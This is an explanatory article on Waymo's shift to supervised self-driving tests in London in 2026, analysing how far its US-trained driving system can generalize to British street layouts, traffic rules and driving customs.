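# Waymo's Driving System in London: Moving from US Cities to British Roads in 2026

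## What did Waymo announce in London in April 2026?

Waymo is an American company that runs taxis without human drivers. On 14 April 2026 it announced that its software had begun to control cars on public roads in London, with a trained specialist behind the wheel who could take over. Previously, people had driven the company's London cars while the sensors recorded. The switch had taken place within the "past few weeks", according to Sky News' *Autonomous robo-taxis now driving themselves on British streets* (2026).

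The cars are electric Jaguar I-Paces. Coast FM's *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'* (2026) reported around 24 of them on London's streets in January, and by June the London Assembly (2026), the elected body that scrutinizes the mayor, put the fleet at 100. New Mobility News' *Waymo to launch self-driving taxis in London in 2026* (2025) gives the planned test area as 259 square kilometres (100 square miles). That is about a sixth of Greater London. The area reaches into 19 boroughs and the City of London, the historic financial district, according to Highways News' *Waymo announces 19 London Boroughs (and the City of London)*.

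Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said at the time that the company's core driving AI was "generalizing very well". The news site Semafor quoted him and added its own contrast between London's "medieval layouts and narrow, winding streets" and the largely grid-based American cities where Waymo launched. Journalists often return to this theme. The summary of The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026), for instance, also mentions the city's medieval layout. In the words Semafor quoted, Dolgov did not name any feature of London that the software had mastered.

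Dolgov published no measurements with the claim, such as how many miles the software had driven in London or how often specialists had taken over. Some coverage also loosened the wording. In The Independent's *Waymo brings self-driving taxis to its newest city to begin testing* (2026), Dolgov's point became that the AI was "performing well". That is a different claim, since training a system on London can also make it perform well there.

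Waymo grew out of Google's self-driving car project and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It launched its first robotaxis in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2018, according to LBC's *Waymo's self-driving robotaxis arrive in London ahead of 2026 UK launch*. By April 2026 it was operating in 11 US cities and providing more than 500,000 rides a week, as Just Auto reported. Its product is the Waymo Driver, a complete driving system of sensors, onboard computer and software that it fits to other manufacturers' cars. The sensors are cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The software uses their readings to work out what surrounds the car, predict how other road users will move and choose a path. In an older application to run driverless cars, Waymo defined such a system as hardware and software "collectively capable of performing the entire dynamic driving task".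 Driver-assistance features in ordinary cars do not meet that definition because they rely on a human to watch the road. The London cars carry the fifth generation of the Waymo Driver, according to a photo caption in *Waymo tests robotaxis with a safety driver in London* (Awan, 2026).

The April step was part of a plan that Waymo (2025) announced the previous October to offer Londoners rides with no human behind the wheel in 2026. According to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), no company had opened a driverless passenger service in London by October 2026. In early December, Waymo was still carrying no paying passengers there, and no one had reported a Waymo car driving in the city without a specialist on board.

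### What each stage of testing can prove

In April 2026, Waymo moved from the first to the second of three stages in its plan for London. In the first stage, manual driving, people drive the cars to map the streets and collect data. In the second, supervised autonomous driving, the software drives with a specialist at the wheel. In the third, rider-only driving, the software drives with no human driver in the car.

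Engineers can use recordings from manual driving to build a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, signals and crossings, and to train the software. They can also run the software on a recording to check whether it detects a pedestrian between two parked vans, or whether it would have chosen a path similar to the specialist's. Recordings are much less useful for judging how the software would cope with the consequences of its own choices. For example, if the specialist waited at a narrow gap where the software would have crept forward, the recording cannot show how the oncoming driver would have reacted to that.

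Supervised autonomous driving removes this problem, because the software's choices now affect the traffic around it. A long run without takeovers is evidence that the software can handle ordinary London driving, and each takeover gives engineers a situation to study. But when a specialist brakes in time, engineers have to estimate the most important outcome, whether the car would otherwise have crashed, so the crash record from this stage reflects how the software and the specialist performed together.

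Mileage also limits what testing can show. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if a fleet drives *N* miles without a particular kind of crash, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*N* crashes per mile. So 100,000 miles without a serious crash would still be compatible with a rate of about three per 100,000 miles, which is far higher than the rate for human drivers. Supervised testing on that scale can expose common faults but provides very little evidence about rare disasters.

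Only rider-only driving tests the system with nobody on board to take over, though remote staff can still help. For example, Saswat Panigrahi, Waymo's chief product officer, told Koopman in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* that when a police officer has just arrived at an emergency scene and waves the car through a red light, the car can query a remote operator about whether that person has the authority to do so. The crash record of rider-only driving is still the most direct evidence of whether the system is safe, but it arrives too late to justify removing the specialist. That decision has to rest on supervised driving, simulation and the system's record in other cities, so the more Waymo's American experience applies in London, the fewer London miles the company needs before it can reasonably let the cars drive alone.

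### What "generalizing" means for a driving system

Dolgov's word comes from machine learning, in which engineers train a model on examples instead of writing a rule for every situation. Generalization means performing well in conditions that were absent from the training data or rare in it. For example, a model trained on many thousands of cyclists in Phoenix and San Francisco is generalizing if it leaves enough room for a cyclist on an unfamiliar street in Islington. A model that drives well only at the junctions in its training data has in effect memorized them.

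All driving takes some generalization, but driving in a new country takes more because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in the training data and those the system meets in use. Sometimes only the frequency changes. San Francisco has narrow streets with cars parked along both sides, but a car in London may meet them more often. In other cases, the same sight calls for a different response. An oncoming car on your right is in the correct lane in London but in the wrong lane in Phoenix. Panigrahi gave the example of emergency vehicles, whose sirens vary slightly between cities and whose flashing and solid lights mean different things in different places.

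More driving in America can prepare a system for things that are uncommon there. Because it cannot teach the system rules that apply only in Britain, engineers have to provide those through local data, through the map or by writing them in directly.

The hardest test of generalization is zero-shot transfer, the use of a trained system in a new place without any training data from that place. For Waymo, this would mean driving in London with the software that drives in Phoenix, before any London recordings had entered its training. The term concerns only training data, so the attempt would still be zero-shot if the car carried a detailed map of London.

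The usual alternative is fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data, here from the new city. London recordings might, for example, help the model learn how buses pull out from stops. Fine-tuning takes far less data than training from scratch because the model can already drive. However, good results afterwards are harder to interpret, since they partly reflect practice in the city where the model is tested. Panigrahi described something a little different to Koopman. Waymo trains large models on data from its whole fleet, and Panigrahi said those models improve as the data becomes more diverse. That sounds closer to adding London data to a common pool than to fine-tuning a separate London version, though both approaches use local data.

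A claim about generalization also needs to specify the conditions it covers. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to drive itself. A system might be ready for side streets at 20 miles per hour in dry weather but not for a motorway in fog. The domain also includes geography. In its older application, Waymo explained that its driverless cars kept to a defined area in which it had already tested them extensively. It plans something similar in London, where Panigrahi expects a service to begin with a few cars in a smaller area than the one in which Waymo is testing. "Generalizing very well" could be true of quiet residential roads at night but false of the West End on a wet Friday evening, and it is unclear from the quote which conditions Dolgov had in mind.

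### Three readings of Dolgov's claim

"Generalizing very well" could mean that the system works in London with no local data, needs only a little local data, or is already safe enough there to drive alone. Waymo's statement supports these claims to very different degrees.

The April announcement does not support the claim that the system needs no local data. Waymo (2026) said that trained local drivers had covered "tens of thousands of miles" on London roads, which had allowed its team to train the Waymo Driver in a simulated London. The software had therefore trained on material from London before it took control of a car there. Waymo's engineers may also have run a zero-shot test in private, perhaps by trying the American software on the first London recordings, and Dolgov may have been thinking of the results. If so, the company did not publish them.

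The announcement also does not support the claim that the system is already safe enough to drive alone. Waymo kept a specialist in every car, and Dolgov, in The Independent's paraphrase, called the testing a crucial step towards rider-only deployment, which implies that the case for removing the specialist was not yet complete. Waymo cited its American crash figures in the announcement, but those figures describe driving on other roads, and the London Assembly Transport Committee remained "unconvinced" that they would necessarily carry over to London. One expert had also cautioned in Traffic Technology Today that Waymo's safety claims still lacked independent and objective assessment.

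The announcement does offer some support for the claim that the system needs only a little local data. "Tens of thousands" suggests fewer than 100,000 miles in London, which is less than 0.06% of the 170 million fully autonomous miles Waymo counted in the United States in the same post. If the software could take over in London traffic after so little local driving, most of its skill must have come from elsewhere.

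Even this reading is tentative. Road miles are only part of the local data, and Waymo did not disclose how much the system had practised in the simulated London. Miles are also a crude measure, since a mile of crowded high street contains many more encounters than a mile of wide suburban road. Waymo wrote that "this methodical approach ensures the Waymo Driver safely generalises to new environments", referring to the closed-course trials, the local miles and the simulated city together. A machine-learning researcher would probably call part of that process adaptation, and would want to know how well the software drove before and after it. Waymo gave neither figure for London, so the announcement shows that the local mileage was small, but not how well the system drove afterwards.

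## How do London's roads differ from those of the US cities where Waymo operates?

The more London's roads differ from American ones, the more the Waymo Driver has to generalize. Priority, road width and the habits of other road users affect how to drive along a street more than its compass direction does, but journalists usually describe the difference as one of layout. Wells, in *Can driverless cabs handle London?*, called London "a labyrinth" and contrasted it with the "forgiving grid system" of San Francisco, Phoenix and Dallas. heise online's *Waymo in London* draws the same contrast and treats San Francisco as a strict grid. Street data partly support this contrast.

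### How grid-like are the cities?

The planning researcher Geoff Boeing (2018), in *Urban Spatial Order*, measured how closely the streets of 100 cities follow a grid. Using OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, Boeing took the compass bearing of each stretch of street between junctions, counted it in both directions, and sorted the bearings into 36 bins of 10 degrees each. The next step was to calculate the entropy of the bearings, which is higher the more evenly they spread around the compass:

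*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of bearings in bin *i*. If streets run equally in every direction, *H* is ln 36, or about 3.584. In a perfect grid the bearings fall equally into four bins, such as north, east, south and west, and *H* is ln 4, or about 1.386. Boeing then rescaled the entropy into a score, φ (phi):

φ = 1 − [(*H* − 1.386) / (3.584 − 1.386)]²

A city's φ is 0 if its streets run evenly in all directions and 1 if they form a single perfect grid. Phoenix's *H* of 2.801 is 64% of the way from a perfect grid to complete disorder. Squaring 0.64 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a φ of about 0.59. London's *H* of 3.566 is almost the maximum, and its φ is only 0.015.

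The table shows Boeing's figures for London, Boston (as an example of an irregular American city), and six cities where Waymo carries passengers. Four-way junctions and dead ends are each given as a percentage of all junctions and dead ends combined. The last column shows how much longer the streets are than straight lines between the same points.

| City | φ | Four-way junctions | Dead ends | Median distance between junctions | Extra length from bends |
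|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.015 | 7% | 25% | 70 m | 6.1% |
| Boston | 0.026 | 21% | 14% | 77 m | 3.9% |
| San Francisco | 0.278 | 45% | 9% | 94 m | 3.3% |
| Dallas | 0.305 | 32% | 9% | 106 m | 4.2% |
| Atlanta | 0.315 | 15% | 16% | 113 m | 7.4% |
| Los Angeles | 0.348 | 27% | 17% | 110 m | 4.8% |
| Phoenix | 0.586 | 17% | 19% | 97 m | 7.3% |
| Miami | 0.811 | 41% | 7% | 97 m | 2.3% |

London's streets are far from a grid, as are those of most European cities in the study. The European cities have an average φ of 0.033, compared with 0.427 for the American and Canadian ones. But the American cities vary widely, and San Francisco, Dallas and Atlanta each score less than a third of what a single perfect grid would. San Francisco's score probably understates how regular its streets are, because φ falls when a city has several grids at different angles. Boeing found this in Buenos Aires,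 which, like San Francisco, has straight streets and many four-way junctions.

Atlanta is a better example of Waymo driving on streets that don't form a grid. It has few four-way junctions, and its streets, like those of Phoenix, wind slightly more than London's. Waymo has also kept adding cities, and was open to riders in 14 by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

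A low score doesn't necessarily make a city hard for a driverless car. Boeing (2019), in *Urban Street Network Orientation*, pointed out that someone who turns right in Boston may have little idea where they will end up. That is a problem for people who navigate by their sense of direction, but much less of a problem for a car that plans its route on a map.

Only a small part of the area where Waymo is testing has medieval streets. London's medieval street plan survives mainly in the City of London, which covers about one of the 100 square miles. The boroughs on Waymo's list include Ealing, Brent and Redbridge, where most streets date from the 19th and 20th centuries. Street layouts can also be irregular without being old. Charlotte, North Carolina, is the least grid-like of the 100 cities in Boeing's study, while planners laid out many medieval towns on rough grids. London's high share of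 dead ends may come more from suburban cul-de-sacs than from medieval lanes.

London's junctions are closer together than those of the American cities in the table, but lower speeds can give a driver as much time between them. A car takes about eight seconds to cover London's median of 70 metres at 20 mph, and about seven seconds to cover Phoenix's 97 metres at 30 mph. Boeing's figures leave out most of what a driver has to deal with between junctions, including the width of the road, parked cars and people.

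### Driving on the left and roundabouts

London's roads differ from those in Waymo's US cities in three ways that affect driving decisions: geometry, written rules and custom. Geometry is the physical shape of the road, which engineers can measure and map. Most of the written rules appear in the Highway Code, the official guide for road users in Great Britain, which uses "MUST" for legal requirements and "should" for advice. Custom is what drivers do when the rules leave a choice open or when many people ignore them.

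The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)* covers the rule to drive on the left and its consequences. A right turn crosses oncoming traffic, as a left turn does in America, and traffic on a roundabout comes from the right. Most of this mirrors American driving. When two cars approach a crossroads from opposite directions and both want to turn right, they can pass either behind or in front of each other. Passing behind is generally safer because both drivers get a clear view of approaching traffic. The choice can depend on the position of the other car, so each driver has to work out which method the other intends to use.

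Waymo brought its London test cars from its American fleet, so the steering wheel is on the left. The specialist behind the wheel therefore sits next to the kerb and has a worse view past a parked van than a driver in a British car would. The software avoids this problem because the car has sensors all around it.

Roundabouts involve both the shape of the road and a written rule, which is to give way to traffic from the right unless signs, markings or lights indicate otherwise. Wells asked whether Waymo's cars could handle Hyde Park Corner at rush hour. But on a roundabout that large, lane markings and traffic lights settle many questions of who goes where.

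A mini-roundabout may take more judgement than a larger roundabout. It is often just a painted circle in a small junction, and drivers have less room to manoeuvre and less time to signal. If three cars arrive at the same moment from three directions, each has another on its right, so all three should wait under the rule of giving way to the right. In practice, one driver edges forward or waves another on, by custom. Many small American junctions have a stop sign on every approach, and the first car to stop usually goes first, so experience of those junctions is only partly useful at a mini-roundabout.

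### Streets one car wide

On many London streets, parked cars leave room for only one moving vehicle even though traffic runs in both directions. Under the Highway Code, drivers should give way to oncoming vehicles before passing parked cars on their own side. But if cars are parked on both sides, this rule applies to both drivers, so it doesn't determine who goes first.

The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* includes advice on reversing to a passing place on single-track roads if necessary, but this advice is in the part on country roads. London streets rarely have official passing places, so drivers use gaps between parked cars or the entrances to side streets.

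London drivers settle who goes first in what a New York Times article, republished by The Irish Times in September 2026, called "an unspoken language". One driver slows down and pulls in, or flashes their headlights to mean "come through". Under the Highway Code, however, drivers should flash their lights only to show that they are there, and should never assume that a flash is an invitation to proceed. A self-driving car that followed this advice too rigidly might sit still while the other driver waited for it to go, but one that treated every flash as an invitation would sometimes pull out in front of a driver who was warning that they weren't stopping.

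Custom is the hardest of the three kinds of difference to specify. Nobody has written down how long to wait at a narrow gap before edging forward, and the right wait depends on what the other driver expects. A driver who misjudges that expectation can cause a collision by going or block the street by waiting. Expectations may also vary with the size of the vehicles, the time of day and the queue behind each car. Recordings of human drivers show what people did, but often not which small movement persuaded them to do it. Testing software on these encounters is also hard, because two good drivers might handle the same one differently.

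Phil Farrelly, a black-cab driver, described a failure of this kind in the same New York Times article. He said two autonomous cars had met facing each other on a one-lane road near Tower Bridge, and traffic backed up until their safety drivers took over. This is weak evidence about Waymo, because several companies were testing in London and the article does not identify the cars. But two cautious systems could get stuck this way if each waited for the other to move.

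Sometimes a car can only get out of a narrow street by reversing. This is legal as long as the car reverses no further than necessary, but Koopman reported that residents of Shoreditch, in east London, had complained that Waymo's cars repeatedly reversed down a narrow street during overnight testing.

### People crossing the road

A zebra crossing has no traffic lights. It is marked by black and white stripes across the road and Belisha beacons, which are flashing amber globes on striped poles. Engineers can map these features, and the Highway Code clearly states that drivers should give way to people waiting to cross and must by law give way to anyone who has moved onto the crossing. It is harder to judge whether someone on the kerb wants to cross or is just checking their phone. American cities also have crossings without signals, so this problem is not new to Waymo.

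Small differences in the layout of a pedestrian crossing can change the rule for drivers. A zebra crossing with a central island counts as two crossings. A pelican crossing, where pedestrians use a button to operate the traffic lights, counts as one if it goes straight across, even with an island. At a pelican crossing, a flashing amber light follows the red, and drivers may then proceed with caution if nobody is on the crossing.

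Pedestrians can also legally cross almost anywhere else. The Highway Code's *Rules for pedestrians (1 to 35)* bars them from motorways and slip roads except in an emergency, but on ordinary streets it mostly offers advice about where and when to cross. Coast FM contrasted London with American cities "where jaywalking is a crime". A Waymo spokesperson, Ethan Teicher, replied that the company sees "a lot of jaywalkers in San Francisco". Pedestrians' behaviour may therefore differ less than the written rules do. American law also varies. In California, a law in force since 2023 stops police from penalizing people for crossing outside a crosswalk unless there is an immediate danger of a collision.

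Cars probably encounter people in the road more often in London than in the US cities where Waymo operates. Alex Kendall, the chief executive of Waymo's British rival Wayve, said that London has more than 10 times as many cyclists and pedestrians as cities like San Francisco, and more than 10 times the roadworks, according to CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel*. Wayve developed its system in London, so Kendall has an interest in presenting the city as difficult, and his figures are best treated as a rough impression. Even if the difference is much smaller, situations that are occasional in an American city would be routine in London.

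Another British rule is that drivers turning into a side road should give way to people who are crossing it or waiting to cross. The rule is easy to write into software, but following it can be risky where it isn't customary, because the driver behind may not expect a car to stop halfway through a turn for someone who is still on the pavement.

### Signals, lanes and cyclists

British and American traffic lights differ mainly in their written rules, which engineers can specify exactly. British lights show red and amber together before green, while American lights normally go straight from red to green. Under the Highway Code's *Light signals controlling traffic*, red and amber together still mean stop. Most American states let drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, unless a sign forbids it. In Britain, the equivalent left turn at red is illegal without a green arrow.

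British junctions have their main signals at the stop line and usually a second set on the far side, according to the government guide *Traffic signals*, while many American junctions have signals only on the far side.

The rule for box junctions is precise but can be hard to follow. Drivers must not enter the box, marked with yellow criss-cross lines, until their exit is clear. A car turning right may wait inside if only oncoming traffic or other cars waiting to turn right are blocking it. A driver has to predict whether the queue ahead will leave a space, and someone else may take that space first.

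When a reporter for The National rode in another company's self-driving shuttle in Milton Keynes, the shuttle needed several attempts to cross a box junction because oncoming drivers kept encroaching. Milton Keynes is a modern planned town with a grid of main roads, so the other drivers' habits caused the trouble, not a medieval street layout.

Bus lane rules and hours vary from street to street. Cars should generally stay out of bus lanes during their hours of operation, so the correct lane at noon may be different from the correct lane at midnight. A detailed map can hold this information as long as someone keeps it up to date. The standard speed limit on English roads with street lights is 30 mph, but some built-up areas, including much of London, have local limits of 20 mph.

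Road geometry, written rules and custom all affect how a car should overtake a cyclist. Under the written rules, drivers should, as a guide, leave at least 1.5 metres at speeds of up to 30 mph, and should wait behind if there is not enough room. A car two metres wide therefore needs at least 3.5 metres of clear road beside the cyclist. A street with parked cars on both sides may not have that much space, so the car may have to follow at cycling speed for the whole street. Custom affects how closely the car can follow without intimidating the cyclist, and whether a cyclist who moves towards the kerb is inviting it to pass.

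Cyclists also gather in front of cars at traffic lights. Some junctions have two stop lines, with a waiting area for cyclists between them, and drivers must stop at the first line if the light is amber or red. When the light turns green, a car may have cyclists ahead of it and others coming up on either side.

### Where London may be easier

Some features of London's roads make mistakes less dangerous. Suzy Charman, executive director of the Road Safety Foundation, a British charity, took a test ride in a Waymo car in Atlanta. She told The National she was reassured that London would be the first part of Britain to get such cars, because the city had led the move to 20 mph limits. She said she would worry more about places with higher limits and about single-carriageway main roads with T-junctions, and described roundabouts as "much more forgiving".

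A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 20 mph it has 44% of the energy it has at 30 mph and 25% of the energy it has at 40 mph. Braking distance falls in the same proportion, so a slower car can avoid some crashes and hits less hard in the rest.

Roundabouts help partly because traffic slows down and circulates in one direction, so crashes tend to be glancing rather than head-on or side-on. A single-lane roundabout with four arms also has only eight points where vehicles' paths cross, merge or separate, by the standard engineering count, compared with 32 at an ordinary crossroads. A T-junction has nine, and Boeing's figures suggest that London has a much smaller share of four-way junctions than San Francisco.

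San Francisco may also be better preparation for London than the difference in street layout suggests. David Wong of the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, which represents the British car industry, rode in a Waymo there at rush hour and told The National that the city had "chaotic streets like London". He represents the industry and was describing one ride, but crowds, hills and people stepping into the road are not unique to London.

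A car would not necessarily have fewer crashes in London, because it may meet more cyclists, pedestrians and oncoming vehicles per mile. Cyclists and pedestrians can be seriously injured even at low speeds. But if a system adapted poorly to London, the main problems might be blocked streets, hesitation and minor collisions, which statistics on serious crashes would largely leave out.

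## Which parts of the driving system can be carried from one city to another?

London's differences in geometry, written rules and custom affect different parts of the Waymo Driver. Engineers can put most of the geometry and many of the rules into a new map. The sensors, and much of the software that detects objects, should work in London with little change. Custom is harder because it affects how the software predicts what people will do and chooses a path, both of which it learns from examples. Waymo has described the system's design in some detail but has not published how well each part first performed in London, so any account of what transfers is partly inferred from the design.

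### Sensors and perception

The fifth-generation system on Waymo's Jaguar I-Paces has 29 cameras and five lidars, according to Electrek. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that cameras can read signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar measures the three-dimensional shape of the scene, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain and fog. The cars also have microphones, which can often pick up a siren before the emergency vehicle comes into view, according to Waymo's (2026) announcement of the sixth generation.

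The sensors' measurements should transfer unchanged, because light, laser pulses and radio waves behave the same way in both countries. The London cars came from Waymo's American fleet, so their recordings come from the same kind of sensors, in the same positions, as many of Waymo's American recordings, which removes one possible source of distribution shift.

The next step is perception, in which software turns the sensor readings into a list of objects, each with a type, position, size and speed. People, cars and bicycles look much the same in London and San Francisco, so most of this software should transfer too. Local training examples matter for things that look different, such as Belisha beacons, British road signs and the red-and-amber traffic signal. Lidar should help with unfamiliar objects, because it can measure the distance and size of a West End pedicab even if the software has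 never encountered one.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that Waymo had found visibility was far better with all three types of sensor than with one or more removed. Axios pointed out that this argument suits Waymo commercially, since its rival Tesla relies on cameras alone.

New places can cause perception errors even within one country. In the Fashion District of Los Angeles, hundreds of mannequins stand outside the shops, and Waymo (2020) worried that its software could mistake them for pedestrians waiting to cross. Its mapping cars recorded the mannequins early, so engineers could prepare the system for them.

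### The detailed map

To map a new area, specialists first drive down each street while lidar records its shape. Waymo then processes the recordings into a map and checks it before sharing it with the fleet. Waymo can reuse this method from city to city, so engineers can predict what mapping London will involve, but they still need to make a new map.

A map can also include local traffic laws. In San Francisco's "Safety Zones", where passengers get on and off buses and streetcars, drivers generally may not pass a stopped bus at more than 10 mph. Waymo wrote in 2020 that it was adding these zones to its map as a layer. It could presumably add London's bus lanes, box junctions and 20 mph limits the same way.

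Some map entries help the software predict what other cars will do. If a car is approaching from a side street, the map can show that the car faces a stop sign, and the software can react if it is going too fast to stop. Waymo also gave the example of shops whose roller shutters and dropped kerbs make them look like driveways. With the real driveways marked on the map, the software can identify where a car might come out.

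Waymo calls the map a "prior", meaning an initial estimate that sensor readings can correct. If roadworks have closed a lane, the car can detect the closure, change its route and send the update to other cars. The map matters less for decisions that depend on other people. It can record that a street is 3.5 metres wide between two rows of parked cars, but not which of two drivers approaching each other will pull in.

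### One large model and its smaller copies

Waymo used to rely on many specialized models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green. It has gradually moved to fewer, larger ones. The most important is the Waymo Foundation Model, which the company adapts to several tasks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the model's main components.

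The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time. Its output includes labelled objects and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that can carry information no label covers, such as a slight change in a pedestrian's posture.

The driving VLM is a vision-language model, which works with both images and text. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and fine-tuned it on driving data. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead but the road beside it is clear, and the VLM can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo found that such models are too slow to control a car from moment to moment and judge space poorly, so the faster encoder handles immediate reactions.

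The world decoder uses the output of both components. It predicts what other road users will do, generates possible paths for the car, and produces detailed maps and signals for checking the paths. A slide in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows that the whole model also takes text prompts and the vehicle's history as inputs.

The VLM may give Waymo a head start in London because Gemini's general training data probably included British traffic rules and pictures of British streets. The VLM may have been able to recognize a zebra crossing before Waymo recorded one, though Waymo has not published a test of this. Such prior knowledge would also make zero-shot transfer harder to define, because a model with no London driving data could still have learned a lot about London.

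The foundation model is too large to run in a car. Waymo adapts it into large "teacher" models for three tasks: driving, simulating traffic and judging driving quality. Waymo then uses distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs. The student for driving runs in the car.

In the standard form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as from what actually happened. Suppose a recording shows a pedestrian who waited at the kerb. The recording contains only that one outcome, but the teacher might give a 55% chance of waiting, 35% of crossing and 10% of walking away. Training then adjusts the student to reduce

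−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the teacher gives to outcome *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the student's probability. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Waymo has not published the exact formula it uses.

Distillation adds a step to any transfer. After engineers improve the teacher model with London data, they have to pass the improvement on to the student model, which has less capacity. If the examples used for distillation include few mini-roundabouts, the student may handle them worse than the teacher. Waymo has not disclosed whether its London cars run the same student model as its American ones.

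### Choosing a path and checking it

For each nearby road user, the software predicts several possible movements and how likely each is. It also has to choose a safe, comfortable path that moves the car along its route. These tasks depend on each other, because an oncoming driver may slow down if the Waymo car edges forward and speed up if it waits.

Waymo trains the software partly by imitation, which Vanhoucke, in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, summed up as remembering what the expert did and copying it. Waymo also uses reinforcement learning, in which the software drives in simulation and receives rewards or penalties for the results.

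Much of what the software learns about how road users move should be useful in any city, such as how sharply a cyclist can turn or how much room a bus needs. The new city's map shows the lanes and crossings that make some movements more likely than others. Local examples are most useful for learning local customs, such as how long London drivers wait at a narrow gap and how close cyclists come when they pass queuing traffic. Waymo wrote in 2020 that it used the traffic behaviour it observed in new places to train and evaluate its predictions. Waymo (2023) gave differences in driving culture as a reason for taking its cars on "road trips" to other regions.

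A separate validation layer on the car checks every path the driving model generates and can block any that risks a collision, breaks a traffic law or exceeds a physical limit. According to Axios, rivals including Wayve are developing "end-to-end" systems, in which one neural network turns sensor data directly into steering commands. Thirumalai said Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and found they did not meet its safety standard at its operating scale.

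The physical limits should transfer unchanged, but the traffic laws need a British version. Engineers must also decide how strictly to apply each rule. The Highway Code's "MUST" rules seem suited to firm limits, but a car that treated every "should" that way might often get stuck. Waymo has not published which rules it treats as firm. It describes the validation layer as AI-based, so parts of it may also need British examples.

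### Questions to remote staff

When a situation is ambiguous, the car can send a question to a remote assistant. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of an unusual arrangement of traffic cones, where the assistant might confirm which lane is closed. In harder cases, the assistant can tell the car which lane to use or propose a path. The software still controls the car and can reject the advice.

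Remote assistants take a matter of seconds to answer the car's questions, according to a Waymo letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). At 20 mph, a car travels about 27 metres in three seconds, so the assistants can't help it avoid an imminent collision. Waymo added that most of the time the software resolves the question before anyone answers.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or roughly one for every 43. About half were in the Philippines and the rest in the United States. People drive on the right in both countries, so assistants for London have to learn British rules, as the software does. Waymo's letter says its overseas staff are trained in local road rules and the company will use a mix of local and international staff as it expands abroad.

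A remote assistant's wrong answer can have consequences even though the software can reject it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes a case that the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant had given the car incorrect information. The senator's office asked whether the assistant held an American driving licence, but it did not establish that licensing was the cause.

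Markey's office also asked seven companies how often remote staff help their cars, and none would disclose it, so it is hard to judge how much of Waymo's success in a new city comes from the software alone. If the cars sent remote staff many more questions in London than in Phoenix, that would be a sign that the software had transferred poorly, even though the problem might not show up in the crash record.

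### Why driving on the left is more than a mirror image

Engineers could try to prepare an American model for Britain by mirroring its training data. If they swap left and right in a recording from Phoenix, traffic keeps to the left and cars go clockwise around roundabouts. This is easy when the data consists of lane lines and boxes marking moving objects, but harder with camera images, because the writing on signs comes out backwards. Waymo has not disclosed whether it uses this method.

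American data mirrored left to right would still differ from British driving in some ways. A legal right turn at a red light would become a left turn at a red light, which is illegal in Britain. The data would also contain no red-and-amber signals and few zebra crossings. Mirrored data on how Americans behave at home would not fully represent London's pedestrians either, because some of them are visitors who look the wrong way before stepping out.

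Parked cars are a less obvious problem. On two-way streets, American drivers generally have to park facing the same way as the traffic beside them, while British drivers can usually park facing either way during the day. In American data, a car facing you on your own side of the road is a warning sign because it may be driving the wrong way, but in London it is often parked.

A learned model also has no single setting that engineers can switch from right-side to left-side traffic. If the model has learned from American data that cars follow the marked direction of their lane, it might predict left-side traffic quite well with a correct British map. If it has learned instead that oncoming cars pass on its left, it would predict them in the wrong place even with that map. Both patterns fit ordinary traffic in Phoenix equally well, so engineers can't tell from good predictions there which one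 the model relies on. They would need to test it on left-side traffic.

Explicit rules can correct some of these mistakes, such as by having the validation layer block a path into the oncoming lane. But London drivers often have to cross the centre line to get past parked cars, so the rule needs exceptions, and someone has to decide when they apply. A rule about where the Waymo car may go also doesn't correct a bad prediction about another car. Rejecting bad paths doesn't necessarily produce a good one either, so if the driving model kept proposing paths that were illegal in Britain, the car might be safe but spend much of its time stationary.

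### Waymo's study of scaling

The case for transfer rests partly on the idea that models trained on more data drive better in general. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo measured how prediction improves with larger models, more data and more computation. Their data covered 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving, all done manually by specialists. By April 2026, Waymo's manual mileage in London was less than 2% of that distance.

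In each example, the model received five seconds of traffic history and had to predict the next 11 seconds. The inputs were road lines, the state of traffic lights, and the position, size, heading and speed of each road user. The study did not use camera images, so the data represented pedestrians as moving boxes, without faces or gestures.

The model works somewhat like a language model. It divides movement into small standard steps and predicts them one after another, for eight road users at once. If *S* is the scene and *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on are the steps that all eight take at each moment, the probability of a whole future is

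*p*(*A*₁, *A*₂, … | *S*) = *p*(*A*₁ | *S*) × *p*(*A*₂ | *A*₁, *S*) × …

Each step depends on everyone's earlier steps, so the model can represent a driver who slows down because another has edged forward. This kind of interaction matters on a narrow London street.

Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They used seven budgets of computation and looked for the best balance of model size and data within each. The best number of parameters, *N*, and of training examples, *D*, grew with computation, *C*, as follows:

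*N* ∝ *C*⁰·⁶³ and *D* ∝ *C*⁰·⁴⁴

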